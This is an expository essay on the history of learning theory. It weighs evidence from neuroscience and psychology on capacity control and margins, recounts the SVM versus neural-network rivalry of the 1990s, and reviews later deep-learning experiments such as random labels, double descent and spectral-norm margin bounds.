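Liu and Kersten, in *2D Affine Transformations Cannot Account for Human 3D Object Recognition*, argued that the stored-view network does not fully explain how people recognise objects. Three people learned 11 views of each of several objects made of connected balls or rods, then chose which of two distorted copies of an object was closer to the original. Liu and Kersten compared the participants with four models that store separate flat views, including a Gaussian network like Poggio's and a model that makes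 the best possible use of such views when it can stretch, shear and rotate them.

Liu and Kersten compared performance on learned and new views instead of overall scores, because people could also use shading, which the models lacked. If people used only flat views, their advantage over the models should have been no greater on new views than on learned ones. It was greater for every class of object except flat V-shapes, for which stretching and shearing a picture fully reproduces the effect of rotation. Liu and Kersten concluded that people probably used some three-dimensional information. They also noted that many different models can reproduce the same dependence on viewpoint.

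These results help show what people store and how they measure similarity, which corresponds to choosing the kernel. None of them bears directly on capacity control, because a brain with a better kernel than Poggio's network might or might not penalise complicated functions.

### Cells tuned to views

Nikos Logothetis and Jon Pauls, at Baylor College of Medicine, looked in monkeys for counterparts of the network's hidden units. They taught the animals to recognise wire and blob-like objects that resembled nothing familiar, among many similar distractors. They reported in *Psychophysical and Physiological Evidence for Viewer-centered Object Representations in the Primate* that a monkey familiar with one view of an object recognised it when it was rotated up to about 40° from that view. After training on three to five views, the monkey could usually recognise the object all the way round. When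 the target looked very different from the distractors, as a model of the starship Enterprise did, the monkeys recognised it from every angle without first studying a particular view.

They then recorded from inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system that is essential for recognising objects. In *Shape representation in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys*, Logothetis, Pauls and Poggio describe recordings from 970 cells in two monkeys, of which 796 responded to some visual stimulus. They classed 61 cells as tuned to one or two views of an object the monkey had learned. These cells fired most at a preferred view and less as the object turned away from it. Three others responded to a particular object from any angle, as the network's output unit would. Logothetis and Pauls, describing what appears to be an overlapping set of recordings, report 71 view-tuned and 8 view-invariant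 cells among 773 analysed.

The tuning curves had an average width (standard deviation) of about 29°, the figure used in the paper-clip example. The same formula roughly predicts how well the monkeys should recognise views halfway between two trained ones.

| Angle between trained views | Calculated output halfway | Monkeys' recognition of views in between |
|---|---|---|
| 75° | 0.84 | Complete (above 95%) |
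| 120° | 0.24 | More errors, but above 75% in the published example |
| 160° | 0.04 | No interpolation |

The calculation gives the correct order, although the result at 120° would require a threshold well below 0.5. The cells and the behaviour therefore agree fairly well, which is good evidence for an architecture with tuned units.

The study is much weaker evidence about how the cells acquired their tuning. Logothetis and colleagues argued that training produced it, partly because the share of cells responding to each kind of object seemed to follow the training. The monkey trained mainly on wire objects supplied 133 of the 169 cells that responded more to wires than to anything else. But the other monkey had done slightly more trials with wires, 715,200 against 682,000, and many more with blobs. Logothetis and colleagues acknowledged that two animals were too few for a rigorous statistical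 analysis.

Even if training did produce the tuning, many learning rules could have produced it. Bülthoff and colleagues describe a competing model in which units come to represent single views because connections between active units strengthen and the most active units suppress the rest. This model also recognises new views by their similarity to stored ones, but it does not minimise an error or penalise complexity.

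The width of the tuning is more closely related to capacity, since a network with very narrow units can memorise any labels. Capacity control would predict broader tuning when the animal has few or unreliable examples. The experiments did not test this prediction, measure a margin, or compare a bound with the monkeys' error rate.

The monkeys had a great deal of practice before they could learn an object from a few views. The two animals completed about 760,000 and 1.15 million trials, and needed about six months of training before they could perform the task with any new object. For some wire objects, they also recognised a view from behind that was nearly the mirror image of the one they had learned, and five of the tuned cells responded to both views. A tendency to treat mirror images as the same object, whether innate or learned earlier, lets an animal learn two views from one example.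 This supports the general argument that learning from few examples requires constraints, but it does not support any particular theory of how brains limit capacity.

### A hierarchy above the stored views

Logothetis and colleagues also tested nine of the view-tuned cells with images of different sizes and positions. All nine tolerated changes in size, and three also tolerated changes in position. A simple stored template that compares images point by point would fail under either change.

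Maximilian Riesenhuber and Poggio proposed an explanation in *Hierarchical Models of Object Recognition in Cortex* (1999). Their model alternates two kinds of layer. In one, units combine simple features into more complex ones, such as two edges into a corner. In the other, each unit takes inputs from several units tuned to the same feature at different positions or sizes, and passes on only the largest response. If the feature produces a response of 0.9 at one position and the background produces 0.2 at the others, the output is 0.9, and it stays at 0.9 when the feature moves to another of those positions. Adding the responses instead would mix the feature with the background. View-tuned units at the top of the model tolerated changes in size and position about as well as the recorded cells did.

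In the 1999 model, only the connections to these top units depended on the training views, and the designers fixed everything below them. The model therefore shows how built-in structure can reduce the number of examples needed, as it did in the convolutional networks that read digits at Bell Labs. Its success supports the proposed wiring but does not show whether the learning at the top involves a penalty or a margin.

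A later version learned its intermediate features from unlabelled images. Poggio reported a comparison with 24 people who had to say whether a photograph contained an animal. Each photograph appeared for 20 milliseconds, and a mask followed 30 milliseconds later to limit further processing. The model was right 82% of the time and the people 80%, and the same images tended to be difficult for both, with a correlation of about 0.71. Poggio called the result a surprise, but told the audience "we have a model, not a theory", and no theorem explained why the model generalised.

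### Sparse coding and Purkinje cells

Federico Girosi, a colleague of Poggio's at MIT, found a mathematical link between SVMs and a well-known account of the visual cortex. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field had shown that a system trained to describe natural images with as few active units as possible develops units resembling cells in the primary visual cortex. This is called sparse coding. Girosi's *An Equivalence Between Sparse Approximation and Support Vector Machines* (1998) considered the problem of approximating a function f by a sum of kernels with as few terms as possible, by minimising

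½‖f − Σ aᵢK(x, xᵢ)‖² + ε Σ |aᵢ|.

The second term drives many of the coefficients aᵢ to exactly zero. If the training data contain no noise and the kernel's own norm measures the error, this is the same problem an SVM solves when it fits a curve.

The link between SVMs and sparse coding is stronger mathematically than biologically. An SVM is sparse because it keeps few of its training examples, and it uses the same ones for every input. In sparse coding, few cells are active for any one image, but different images activate different cells. The equivalence also requires noiseless data and an unusual measure of error. It shows that two separate lines of research addressed related problems, but a cell that resembles one of Olshausen and Field's units is not evidence that the cortex maximises a margin.

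Theorists had long compared Purkinje cells in the cerebellum to perceptrons, and Nicolas Brunel and colleagues made the comparison more direct in *Optimal Information Storage and the Distribution of Synaptic Weights* (2004). Each Purkinje cell receives roughly 150,000 inputs from small cells called granule cells, and in earlier recordings about four-fifths of these connections produced no detectable response. Brunel and colleagues asked what distribution of weights a perceptron would have if it used only positive weights and stored as many random associations as possible, each with a given margin.

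They found that more than half the weights should be exactly zero. Some inputs would be most useful with a negative weight, but these connections cannot be negative, so their weights stop at zero. A wider margin increases the number of zeros. The calculated distribution agreed well with the measured one, and implied that a Purkinje cell could learn about 40,000 associations, or roughly one for every four inputs.

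This study used the margin itself, unlike the monkey recordings, but its result concerns memory. A cell that can store any 40,000 random associations has no basis for predicting the next one. The margin only ensures that the cell still gives the right response when noise slightly alters a stored pattern. The comparison was also a fit to existing data, so other explanations for the silent connections remain possible. If the fit is right, it suggests that evolution favoured storing as much as possible at a given reliability, which is different from keeping capacity in proportion to the data.

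### Human categories

In *Classification of Faces in Man and Machine* (2006), Arnulf Graf and colleagues tested whether people classify more like an SVM or like simpler machines. People judged whether photographs of faces were male or female, and rated their confidence. The researchers reduced each photograph to a list of numbers and trained several linear classifiers to reproduce the judgements. These included an SVM and a prototype classifier, which calculates the average male and average female face and assigns each photograph to the nearer one.

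Error rates alone could not show which classifier was most like people. Distance from the boundary was more informative, because people tended to answer faster and more confidently for faces farther from it. Classifiers that rely on examples near the boundary matched this pattern better than the prototype classifier did. In a related experiment, Felix Wichmann, Graf and colleagues altered faces along the direction that each classifier relied on most to tell the sexes apart. As they had predicted, changes along the SVM's direction were among the easiest for people to notice.

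This study comes closest of the behavioural studies to testing the margin, because the classifiers used the same images and differed in how they chose the boundary. But the participants had learned the categories long before, and the classifiers learned from the participants' answers rather than from the faces they had seen in childhood. The match therefore describes the boundary people ended up with. A learner could reach a similar boundary without searching for the widest margin, as the perceptron experiments on digits showed.

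*Does Cognitive Science Need Kernels?* (2009), by Frank Jäkel, Bernhard Schölkopf and Wichmann, connected kernel methods to psychologists' existing "exemplar" models, in which a person remembers individual members of a category and judges a new item by its total similarity to them. If K measures similarity, this total is a sum of kernels, as in a regularisation network. Critics had objected that a person who only memorised examples could not generalise. Jäkel and colleagues replied that kernel machines store examples and generalise very well, given a suitable measure of similarity and, usually, regularisation.

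The reply answers the objection well and explains why results about kernel machines might be relevant to people, but it does not establish that people regularise. The simplest exemplar models give every remembered item the same weight, so they have no penalty to adjust. Researchers could give people different numbers of examples, or mislabel some of them, and test whether a model with a penalty predicts their answers better than one without.

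### Classification capacity in neural populations

Since about 2018 neuroscientists have measured a quantity called manifold capacity. Images of one object or category evoke many patterns of neural activity, which form a cloud, called a manifold, in a space with one dimension per neuron. Manifold capacity is the number of manifolds divided by the number of neurons a linear classifier needs to separate them. If telling two categories apart takes ten neurons, the capacity is 0.2. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) explains that the measure extends earlier work by Cover and by the physicist Elizabeth Gardner on how many single points a perceptron can classify.

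The word "capacity" can mislead here. High manifold capacity means that particular categories are easy to separate, not that a classifier could fit almost any labels. Chou, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Geometry Linked to Untangling Efficiency Reveals Structure and Computation in Neural Populations*, give the approximation

α ≈ (1 + 1/R²)/D,

where R is the effective radius of the clouds and D their effective number of dimensions. With R = 1 and D = 10, α is 0.2. Halving the radius raises it to 0.5, so separating two categories would take only four neurons. They also showed that higher manifold capacity makes a linear readout more robust. The measure is therefore related to the margin, and to the question Steinwart raised in 2001 about which kernels and data produce large margins.

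Chou and colleagues applied it to recordings from two monkeys that viewed objects from eight categories against varied backgrounds. Manifold capacity rose from the image pixels to V4, an intermediate visual area, and from V4 to inferotemporal cortex. It did not rise when they shuffled the category labels. *Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables* (2026) reports the same order for continuous properties such as an object's size and position. The visual system thus seems to transform images so that they are easier to classify, as a good kernel does. But accounts of the geometry do not fully agree. In brain scans of people, Chou and colleagues found that the radius and dimension of the clouds were smallest in the areas specialised for a category. St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2025), in *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*, attributed differences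 in classification accuracy between areas to the distance between the clouds' centres.

Learning can raise manifold capacity too. In one of the mice that Chou and colleagues analysed, capacity had a correlation of 0.76 with the animal's accuracy over 22 sessions of learning to classify sounds. In *Representational learning by optimization of neural manifolds in an olfactory memory network*, Hu, Temiz and colleagues (2026) trained zebrafish to associate one odour, but not another, with food. Manifold capacity for pairs of odours from the same chemical family was on average 9.6% higher in 25 trained fish than in 6 untrained ones, and among the trained fish it predicted how well each told the odours apart. Capacity was also on average 5.6% higher in the trained fish for a family of odours not used in training. The standard deviations of these differences across measurements were larger than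 the averages.

These studies measure how well the data suit a linear classifier, not what keeps an animal from overfitting. Many learning rules could make categories easier to separate, and a classifier that separates the recorded responses may still fail on new ones.

In *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure*, Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung (2024) derived a formula for the error on new cases. Like the physicists of the 1990s, they calculated a typical error for a particular distribution, here a Gaussian. According to The Transmitter's *Error equation predicts brain's ability to generalize*, their classifier compares the average responses to two categories, much as Graf's prototype classifier did. The error depends on four properties of the neurons' activity, including how strongly it follows the relevant variables and how many dimensions it occupies.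 These properties predicted how well a classifier could read out information from recordings in monkeys and rats.

One result resembles Vapnik's advice about small samples. The Kempner Institute's *How the Brain and AI Reuse Old Knowledge in New Situations* reports that activity with few dimensions is better early in learning, and activity with more dimensions becomes better as experience accumulates. The Transmitter reports that the number of dimensions increased in both brains and artificial networks as performance improved. A learner that kept its capacity in proportion to its data would behave this way. The resemblance is only qualitative, because the formula describes how activity is best arranged for one simple classifier and does not identify a mechanism that adjusts capacity. The neuroscientist Valeria Fascianelli, who was not involved in the work, cautioned that the number of dimensions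 may shrink in tasks where an animal must discover a hidden rule.

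## Testimony and publication records

By the late 1990s, researchers could have accepted Vapnik's theory as the explanation of generalisation despite little direct evidence for it. It is hard to tell how many did, because most accounts of the period come from people looking back after 2012, when neural networks had succeeded. Documents from the time are scarcer and often brief, but they are free of hindsight.

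### Two bets at Bell Labs

Vapnik and some leading builders of neural networks worked in the same department at Bell Labs. Law's *Bell Labs and the 'neural' network, 1986–1996* traces the department to 1984, when Larry Jackel and Richard Howard, two heads of hardware research, founded it to build large networks in silicon. Guyon remembers Jackel's group in the 1990s as stimulating and competitive. It included Vapnik, Bottou, Cortes and Yann LeCun, the main designer of the LeNet digit readers.

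In March 1995 Jackel and Vapnik wrote down two bets. The slides for *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*, an online course by Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, reproduce the document, and Hinton explained it in the lecture. Jackel bet that by 2000 people would understand why large networks trained with backpropagation work well on large data sets, and could state the conditions and bounds. Vapnik bet that they would not, but he would still win if he found the explanation himself. Vapnik also bet that by 2005 nobody would be using such networks.

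Hinton told the students that both men were wrong, since each lost the bet he had proposed. Vapnik clearly lost the second bet, because researchers were still setting records with backpropagation in 2003. Jackel had a better case on the first bet than Hinton allowed, because Bartlett's theorem of 1998 gave conditions and a bound for networks with any number of hidden units. But its constants made the bound useless at ordinary sample sizes, and nobody had shown that the theorem accounted for the performance of real networks, so Vapnik deserved to win that bet.

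The first bet is also good evidence that Vapnik did not think VC dimension already explained why large networks worked. He bet that nobody else would find the explanation within five years, which would have made no sense if it were already known. Two people's views don't establish what the whole field believed, but few others knew both the theory and the networks so well.

### A referee's questions

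Leo Breiman, who later challenged the margin explanation of boosting, published an essay in 1995 about refereeing papers for NIPS, the main conference on neural networks and machine learning. He had noticed a growing emphasis on mathematical theory in the submissions, and did not think theory was critical to the field's progress. He wrote that researchers gave conflicting answers to some basic questions: why networks with so many parameters do not overfit, how many parameters they effectively have, why backpropagation does not end in a poor local minimum, and when to stop it.

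Vapnik's colleagues had proposed an answer to the second question in 1992 by calculating effective capacity from the strength of weight decay, and MacKay had proposed a Bayesian answer. Breiman evidently thought neither had settled the question.

Breiman did see some uses for theory. A reader's comment on *The State of Tight Bounds*, a post on a learning-theory blog, lists them. Theory can give comfort, by proving that a method works when everyone already knew it did, or give insight into why it works. It can produce a new method, suggest one that might work, or be a sensible attempt to understand what is going on.

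In *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory*, Vapnik (1999) wrote that the theory had been purely theoretical until the 1990s, when support vector machines (SVMs) made it a tool for creating practical algorithms. A theory can produce new methods without explaining why other methods work. A lecture handout by Vapnik goes further, listing neural networks beside SVMs and boosting as algorithms that "methods of empirical inference" provided in the 1990s. This is hard to defend for neural networks, since several people had invented backpropagation by the mid-1980s without using Vapnik's theory.

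### Acceptance at NIPS

The most direct evidence that referees turned against neural networks comes from *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*, in which Simard, Steinkraus and Platt (2003) report that the organisers of NIPS 2000 found a negative correlation between "neural networks" in a submission's title and its acceptance. The correlation was positive for support vector machines, Bayesian networks and variational methods.

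Bayesian networks represent the probabilistic links between variables as a graph, and variational methods approximate probabilities that are too hard to calculate exactly. Neither depends on VC theory, so the pattern suggests that referees favoured several mathematical approaches, not that they had accepted Vapnik's explanation.

Simard and colleagues don't say how strong the correlation was, and it doesn't prove that referees were biased, because researchers with weak papers may have been more likely to use the older and better-known term. Paper Copilot's *NIPS 2000 Venue Overview* counts 152 accepted papers, three of them with Vapnik as an author, but nobody can work out the acceptance rate for each topic without the number of submissions. The two most frequent authors, with five papers each, were the theoretical neuroscientist Peter Dayan and the physicist William Bialek.

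Simard and colleagues were defending neural networks, but they used Vapnik's vocabulary. They wrote that they controlled the "capacity" of their convolutional network, and therefore its generalisation, by varying the number of hidden units, and that 100 units were best for MNIST. They chose their settings by testing on 10,000 held-back digits and did not calculate a VC dimension. By 2003, even people who did not use the bounds thought in terms of capacity control.

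### Where networks remained in use

Hinton said in the lecture that most serious machine-learning researchers had given up on backpropagation by the late 1990s. But psychologists still used it widely for their models, and companies used it for tasks such as detecting credit-card fraud. LeCun told Tom Mitchell on the podcast *Machine Learning* that products based on the Bell Labs networks, including cheque readers, reached the market in the mid-1990s.

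Citation counts show no general collapse in neural network research either. In *Neurons spike back*, Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) compared citations of 106,278 publications on neural networks with citations of 65,522 on symbolic AI, which programs explicit rules and logic. Networks became clearly dominant again in the mid-1990s, just as they were losing favour at NIPS. The comparison does not show how networks fared against SVMs, because the search terms for neural networks did not include SVMs.

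*La revanche des neurones*, the French version of the paper, also maps which authors were often cited together. Vapnik appears on the same side as Hinton and LeCun, opposite the founders of symbolic AI. From outside machine learning, the dispute between SVM and neural network researchers looked like a disagreement within one camp.

Breiman (2001) estimated that only 2% of statisticians treated nature as a black box and judged methods such as decision trees and neural networks by how well they predicted.

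SVMs also arrived while machine learning and AI were turning more broadly to statistics. Tom Dietterich, who attended the first machine-learning workshop in 1980, recalled in Mitchell's podcast lecture of February 2026 that researchers then had no settled idea of a separate test set. Thomas Haigh points out in his *Communications of the ACM* column that neural networks did not initially drive AI's later shift to probabilistic methods. Jones, in *How We Became Instrumentalists (Again)*, traces the culture that values prediction above all to applied statistics, AI and database management. A researcher could therefore learn to hold back test data and worry about overfitting without accepting, or even knowing, Vapnik's theorems.

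Comparisons with the brain had a separate origin. Law describes how Bell Labs promoted its networks as brain-like from 1987, before Vapnik arrived. The *Financial Times* reported that year that one of the lab's chips mimicked how some brain cells retrieve information, and in 1988 Bell Labs researchers likened their network's feature detectors to those in biological vision. These comparisons concerned wiring and features, not how a learner avoids overfitting.

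### The dispute over convexity

In the 2000s many machine-learning researchers preferred methods with a convex training problem. The quantity that training minimises is convex if, between any two settings of the weights, it never rises above the straight line joining its values at those settings. Training then cannot get stuck in a local minimum worse than the best solution. The training problem is convex for SVMs but generally not for multilayer networks.

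LeCun (2007), in *Who is afraid of non-convex loss functions?*, used the example of the smallest possible multilayer network, which has one input, one hidden unit and one output. It has to return 0.5 for an input of 0.5 and −0.5 for −0.5. If the hidden unit applies the S-shaped function tanh and the output unit only multiplies, weights of 1 and 1.08 do this almost exactly. Weights of −1 and −1.08 do it equally well because the two sign changes cancel. Halfway between these solutions, both weights are zero, so the output is always 0 and the squared error is 0.25 on each example. The error is therefore not convex, but it makes no difference which solution training reaches. LeCun argued that many local minima in large networks are equivalent too.

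The slides include a complaint about an epidemic of "convexivitis" at NIPS. The main evidence is a comparison on two sets of stereo images of objects. In the second set, the objects were shifted and the backgrounds were cluttered.

| Classifier | Error on plain images | Error on shifted, cluttered images |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 18.4% | not given |
| SVM | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Convolutional network | 5.8% | 7.8% |
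| Convolutional network with an SVM as its last layer | not given | 5.9% |

LeCun commented that convexity and VC bounds "don't seem to help" on the harder images. The comparison shows that a general-purpose kernel on raw pixels was a poor choice for these images. It does not show the effect of convexity alone, because the convolutional network also had knowledge of images built into its architecture. The lowest error on the harder images came from training an SVM on features the network had learned, so a convex method worked well once it had suitable inputs.

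LeCun also wrote that when theory and empirical evidence conflict, the theory is wrong. This is a fair reply to anyone who rejected networks because they lacked guarantees, but it does not count against the VC bound, which is only an upper limit on error.

The argument resumed ten years later, at the 2017 NIPS conference. Ali Rahimi, accepting an award for earlier work with Benjamin Recht on making kernel machines faster, compared current machine learning to alchemy. LeCun replied in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that this attitude had led researchers to abandon neural networks for over ten years, despite ample evidence that they worked. He said people had preferred methods they could analyse, like someone who looks for lost keys under a street light because it is easier to see there.

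This account is too favourable to networks. Networks with built-in convolution were clearly ahead on images, but LeCun's own 2007 slides list MNIST error rates of 1.4% for an SVM and 1.5–1.6% for ordinary networks trained without such built-in knowledge. In the late 1990s, someone with data other than images had little empirical reason to prefer a network.

*An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), a follow-up on Recht's blog, denied that backpropagation has special learning properties. Practitioners adjust their architectures until backpropagation or a similar method can fit them, so the surviving models suit it. A better optimiser can then lower the training error but raise the test error. On this view, networks trained without guarantees succeed partly because of selection, and their success does not show that the training method is good in general.

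### Why researchers turned to support vector machines

Much of the testimony about the turn to SVMs comes from the side that later prevailed. In Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *The Oral History of AI*, LeCun describes a "black period" of about ten years when others mocked neural networks, and says he stopped working on them between 1996 and 2002. The three researchers whom Cardon and colleagues interviewed had all taken part in the revival of neural networks. Their memories are good evidence of what it was like to be out of fashion, but less reliable evidence of why others chose differently. Several admissions that helped the other side deserve more weight.

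Hinton conceded in the lecture that SVMs worked well, gave repeatable results, needed less expertise and had a much better theory. The theory's role in their success was less direct than this suggests. Vapnik's 1999 overview describes SVMs as based on the theory, but Guyon, who helped to invent them, remembers a more mixed origin. In 1989 Guyon was comparing neural networks with kernel methods in Paris when two physicists working nearby, Marc Mézard and Werner Krauth, published an algorithm for finding wide margins. The algorithm inspired Guyon's first work on margins at Bell Labs, which tried to widen the margins of multilayer networks. The SVM's kernel also came from Vapnik's old rivals in Moscow.

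Researchers also took up support vector machines before there was a valid guarantee. Microsoft's *Support Vector Machines*, a project page set up in 2001, describes an "energetic research community" that had been growing around the method since the mid-1990s. Shawe-Taylor and colleagues published their full repair of the margin argument only in 1998, and its bound was too loose for practical use. The theory probably attracted people more because it made the method seem well founded than because it could predict the method's error.

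Fashion is hard to separate from this respect for theory. Mitchell remembers speakers in the 1990s who said they were working on "principled" Bayesian methods to set themselves apart from people who merely engineered something that worked. SVMs benefited from this preference for theory, although it was not specific to Vapnik's theory.

A more practical attraction of SVMs was reliable training. An SVM gives the same answer every time for the same data and settings, whereas a neural network's answer can depend on its starting weights. LeCun admitted in 2007 that gradient descent is unreliable when a network is small, particularly when it is just the right size for the problem. His remedy was to make the network much larger than necessary and regularise it, adding that "SVM taught us that". Vapnik's bound had encouraged researchers to make networks no larger than necessary. Anyone who followed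 it would have trained networks of the size that backpropagation handles worst, which may have added to neural networks' reputation for being difficult to train.

Contemporary evidence also supports the claim that networks were hard to use. Simard and colleagues wrote in 2003 that research had slowed because people thought training networks well took "arcane black magic". In their view, convolutional networks were unpopular with engineers because they were complicated to program. In the 1980s LeCun and Bottou had spent six months writing their own simulator, including a programming language to control it. As late as 2007, LeCun was still rebutting the belief that "only Yann can do it" in his slides, by pointing to a programmer who had built such a network independently.

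Hinton said backpropagation failed to show its strengths in the 1990s mainly because computers were thousands of times too slow and labelled data sets hundreds of times too small. Researchers also initialised deep networks with weights that were too small, so the error signal faded before it reached the early layers.

Other evidence roughly supports these figures. Simard and colleagues estimated that hardware had become about 30 times faster in eight years. At that rate, it would have become about 1,500 times faster between 1995 and 2012. When LeCun joined Bell Labs in 1988, the group there considered about 7,000 postal digits a huge data set. The ImageNet collection, on which a deep network won a competition in 2012, had 1.2 million labelled images, about 170 times as many.

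Small data sets also suited SVMs. Training a kernel machine may require comparing every pair of examples, which means about 25 million pairs for 7,000 examples and about 43 billion for the 291,600 cluttered images in LeCun's comparison. With small data sets, researchers could get the SVM's reliability without much computation, and they had few chances to see what networks could learn from more data.

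Hinton's explanation better accounts for why deep networks did nothing spectacular in the 1990s than for why researchers chose SVMs. Computers were fast enough to run either method on small problems, and many researchers still chose the SVM. Hinton himself advised trying an SVM or a Gaussian process on low-dimensional data with a lot of noise and a simple structure. For such problems, choosing SVMs was sensible, whatever researchers thought of the theory behind them.

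Accounts from SVM researchers are scarcer and mostly address other questions. Cristianini, who wrote an SVM textbook with Shawe-Taylor, has drawn on the historian of science Thomas Kuhn to analyse AI's move to data-driven methods as a paradigm change. His account covers the rise of machine learning as a whole.

Vapnik's later comments are mainly about how knowledge ought to advance. KDnuggets' *Does Deep Learning Come from the Devil?* (2015) reports a conference discussion in which Vapnik acknowledged deep learning's impressive results but said that it had the flavour of brute force. He also suggested that ideas come either from God, who is clever, or from the devil, who is not. Yet in an interview quoted in the LessWrong forum post *Link*, he had said that in a complex world one should give up explaining in order to predict better, an argument LeCun could have used to defend neural networks.

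## Later experiments on deep networks

The success of deep networks after 2012 settled whether large networks could predict well, but it did not explain why they do. That question became easier to study, because researchers could now train thousands of networks with over a million weights each and check whether capacity, margins or flat minima explained the results.

### Random labels

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) reported a very simple experiment that challenged the 1990s account more than any other. Zhang and colleagues took CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories such as cats and trucks, and replaced every label with a random one. They then trained several networks on the relabelled photographs without changing any settings. Nothing in a photograph predicts a random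 label, so no method can get more than 10% of new images right on average.

The table gives their results without weight decay or other explicit regularisation. With the true labels, all four networks had zero training error.

| Network | Weights | Test error, true labels | Training error, random labels | Test error, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 14.3% | 0% | 90.2% |
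| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 23.9% | 0.2% | 90.1% |
| Ordinary, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 47.6% | 0% | 89.5% |
| Ordinary, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 49.5% | 0.7% | 89.4% |

Fitting the random labels took longer than fitting the true ones by only a small constant factor. The networks could also fit labels to images of pure noise. On ImageNet, a larger network learned 95.2% of about a million random labels from 1,000 categories.

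Ordinary training found weights that fitted the random labels, which was surprising even though the networks had room for them. Fifty thousand random labels contain about 166,000 bits, or a tenth of a bit for each of the Inception network's weights, far below the 1.5 bits per weight of Carnegie Mellon folklore. If training could reach only one labelling in a hundred, it would have a 1% chance of fitting a random labelling. The networks fitted the random labels they were given, so training can evidently reach most labellings of these photographs. Defenders of capacity control could therefore no longer say that training reaches only a small part of the hypothesis class, and so uses much less capacity than the architecture suggests.

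This result refutes the claim that the networks generalise because their architecture, alone or combined with their training method, can fit only a limited range of patterns. Any measure of that range is the same for true and random labels, yet the gap between training and test error was 14 percentage points with the true labels and 90 with the random ones. The objection applies to both VC dimension and Rademacher complexity, a later measure of how well a class of functions can fit random labels on average. Training time alone is also unlikely to explain the difference, since the random labels took only slightly longer to fit.

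The VC theorem itself is unharmed. Its bound for such networks is above 100%, which is true for both sets of labels.

The experiment also does not rule out explanations that depend on which function training finds. A network that has learned real categories may have smaller weights, wider margins or a shorter description than the same network after it has memorised random labels. Zhang and colleagues set aside Bartlett's 1990s theorem partly because it covers sigmoid units, while modern networks mostly use ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input on unchanged. They added that later versions with other measures of weight size did not seem to explain their results either.

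They also tested explicit regularisation. Weight decay and randomly cropped copies of the images together cut the Inception network's test error from 14.3% to 11.0%, a useful but modest improvement. The architecture mattered much more. The ordinary network with three hidden layers had slightly more weights than the Inception network and also fitted its training images perfectly, but its test error was more than three times as high. As with the handwritten digits of the 1990s, built-in knowledge of images reduced test error in a way that the number of weights would not predict.

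Networks learn something about images even from random labels. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) describes networks that trained first on random labels and then on new photographs with real labels. The early training sometimes helped, but under other conditions it hurt because the later layers had become too specialised.

### Fitting noise and predicting well

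In 2018 Mikhail Belkin, Siyuan Ma and Soumik Mandal showed that kernel machines, like neural networks, can fit noisy training data perfectly and still predict well.

In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain why this is awkward for the classical bounds. Suppose the labels are random enough that even the best possible rule errs on 20% of new cases. A machine that fits every training example has zero training error and at least 20% test error, so the gap is at least 20 percentage points, however much data it has. The classical argument relies on this gap shrinking as the number of examples grows.

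They conclude that any bound on the gap must be vacuous in such cases, which is too strong, since a bound of 25% would still be informative. But a useful bound would have to lie between the machine's actual error and the 50% expected from guessing, and nobody had a reason to expect the existing formulas to give a value in that range. Belkin, Ma and Mandal found that when labels are noisy, the norms in kernel bounds grow with the training set, which cancels the benefit of more data. The objection is weaker for clean data such as MNIST, where the best possible error is close to zero.

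In 2019 Belkin and other colleagues showed that double descent occurs in neural networks and in ensembles of decision trees. As these models grow, their test error rises and later falls. Physicists had found the same pattern in linear classifiers thirty years earlier. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) treats double descent as a sign that traditional theory breaks down for overparameterised networks.

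The bounds still hold, but the advice people drew from them, to choose a model of intermediate size, fails. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) argues that double descent is not specific to neural networks, and reproduces it with a linear model. Wilson tracks the "effective dimensionality", the same sum over curvatures that Guyon's group and MacKay calculated in 1992. This sum rises until the model can just fit the data, then falls along with the test error as more weights are added.

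On this evidence, double descent counts against measuring capacity by the number of weights, but not against every other measure. Alicia Curth and colleagues made a similar argument in 2023, showing that for several simpler methods the second descent disappears when error is plotted against the effective number of parameters. They did not examine deep networks.

Wilson's simplest example is a polynomial of order 150. The training penalises the coefficient of xʲ by γʲ times its square, with γ greater than 1. If γ is 2, the penalty on a coefficient of x¹⁰ is 1,024 times that on a constant of the same size. The fitted polynomial therefore uses high powers only where low ones are not enough. It describes smooth data reasonably well but can also fit pure noise exactly. The order 20 polynomial of Caruana and colleagues did badly with far fewer coefficients because its training did not favour low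 powers. Wilson uses the term "soft inductive bias" for a preference for some functions that does not rule out the others.

### Margins in deep networks

Bartlett returned to margins in 2017, with Dylan Foster and Matus Telgarsky. Their bound covers ReLU networks and measures each layer by its spectral norm, the greatest factor by which the layer can stretch any input. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it has the form

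test error ≤ (share of training examples with margin below γ) + B s₁s₂…s_L R/(γ√m),

where B limits the length of the inputs, m is the number of training examples, s₁ to s_L are the spectral norms of the L layers, and R measures how far the weights have moved from their starting values, relative to those norms.

The product of the norms limits how much the whole network can magnify a small change in its input. Five layers that each stretch a change by at most a factor of 2 can together magnify it by at most 32. A margin of 10 means more in such a network than in one that magnifies changes a thousandfold. The bound is also much less sensitive to depth than Bartlett's 1998 result. In a five-layer network, doubling the norm of every layer multiplies the added term by 2⁵ = 32, whereas doubling the limit on the weights in the earlier theorem multiplies the corresponding term by about 2¹⁵ = 32,768.

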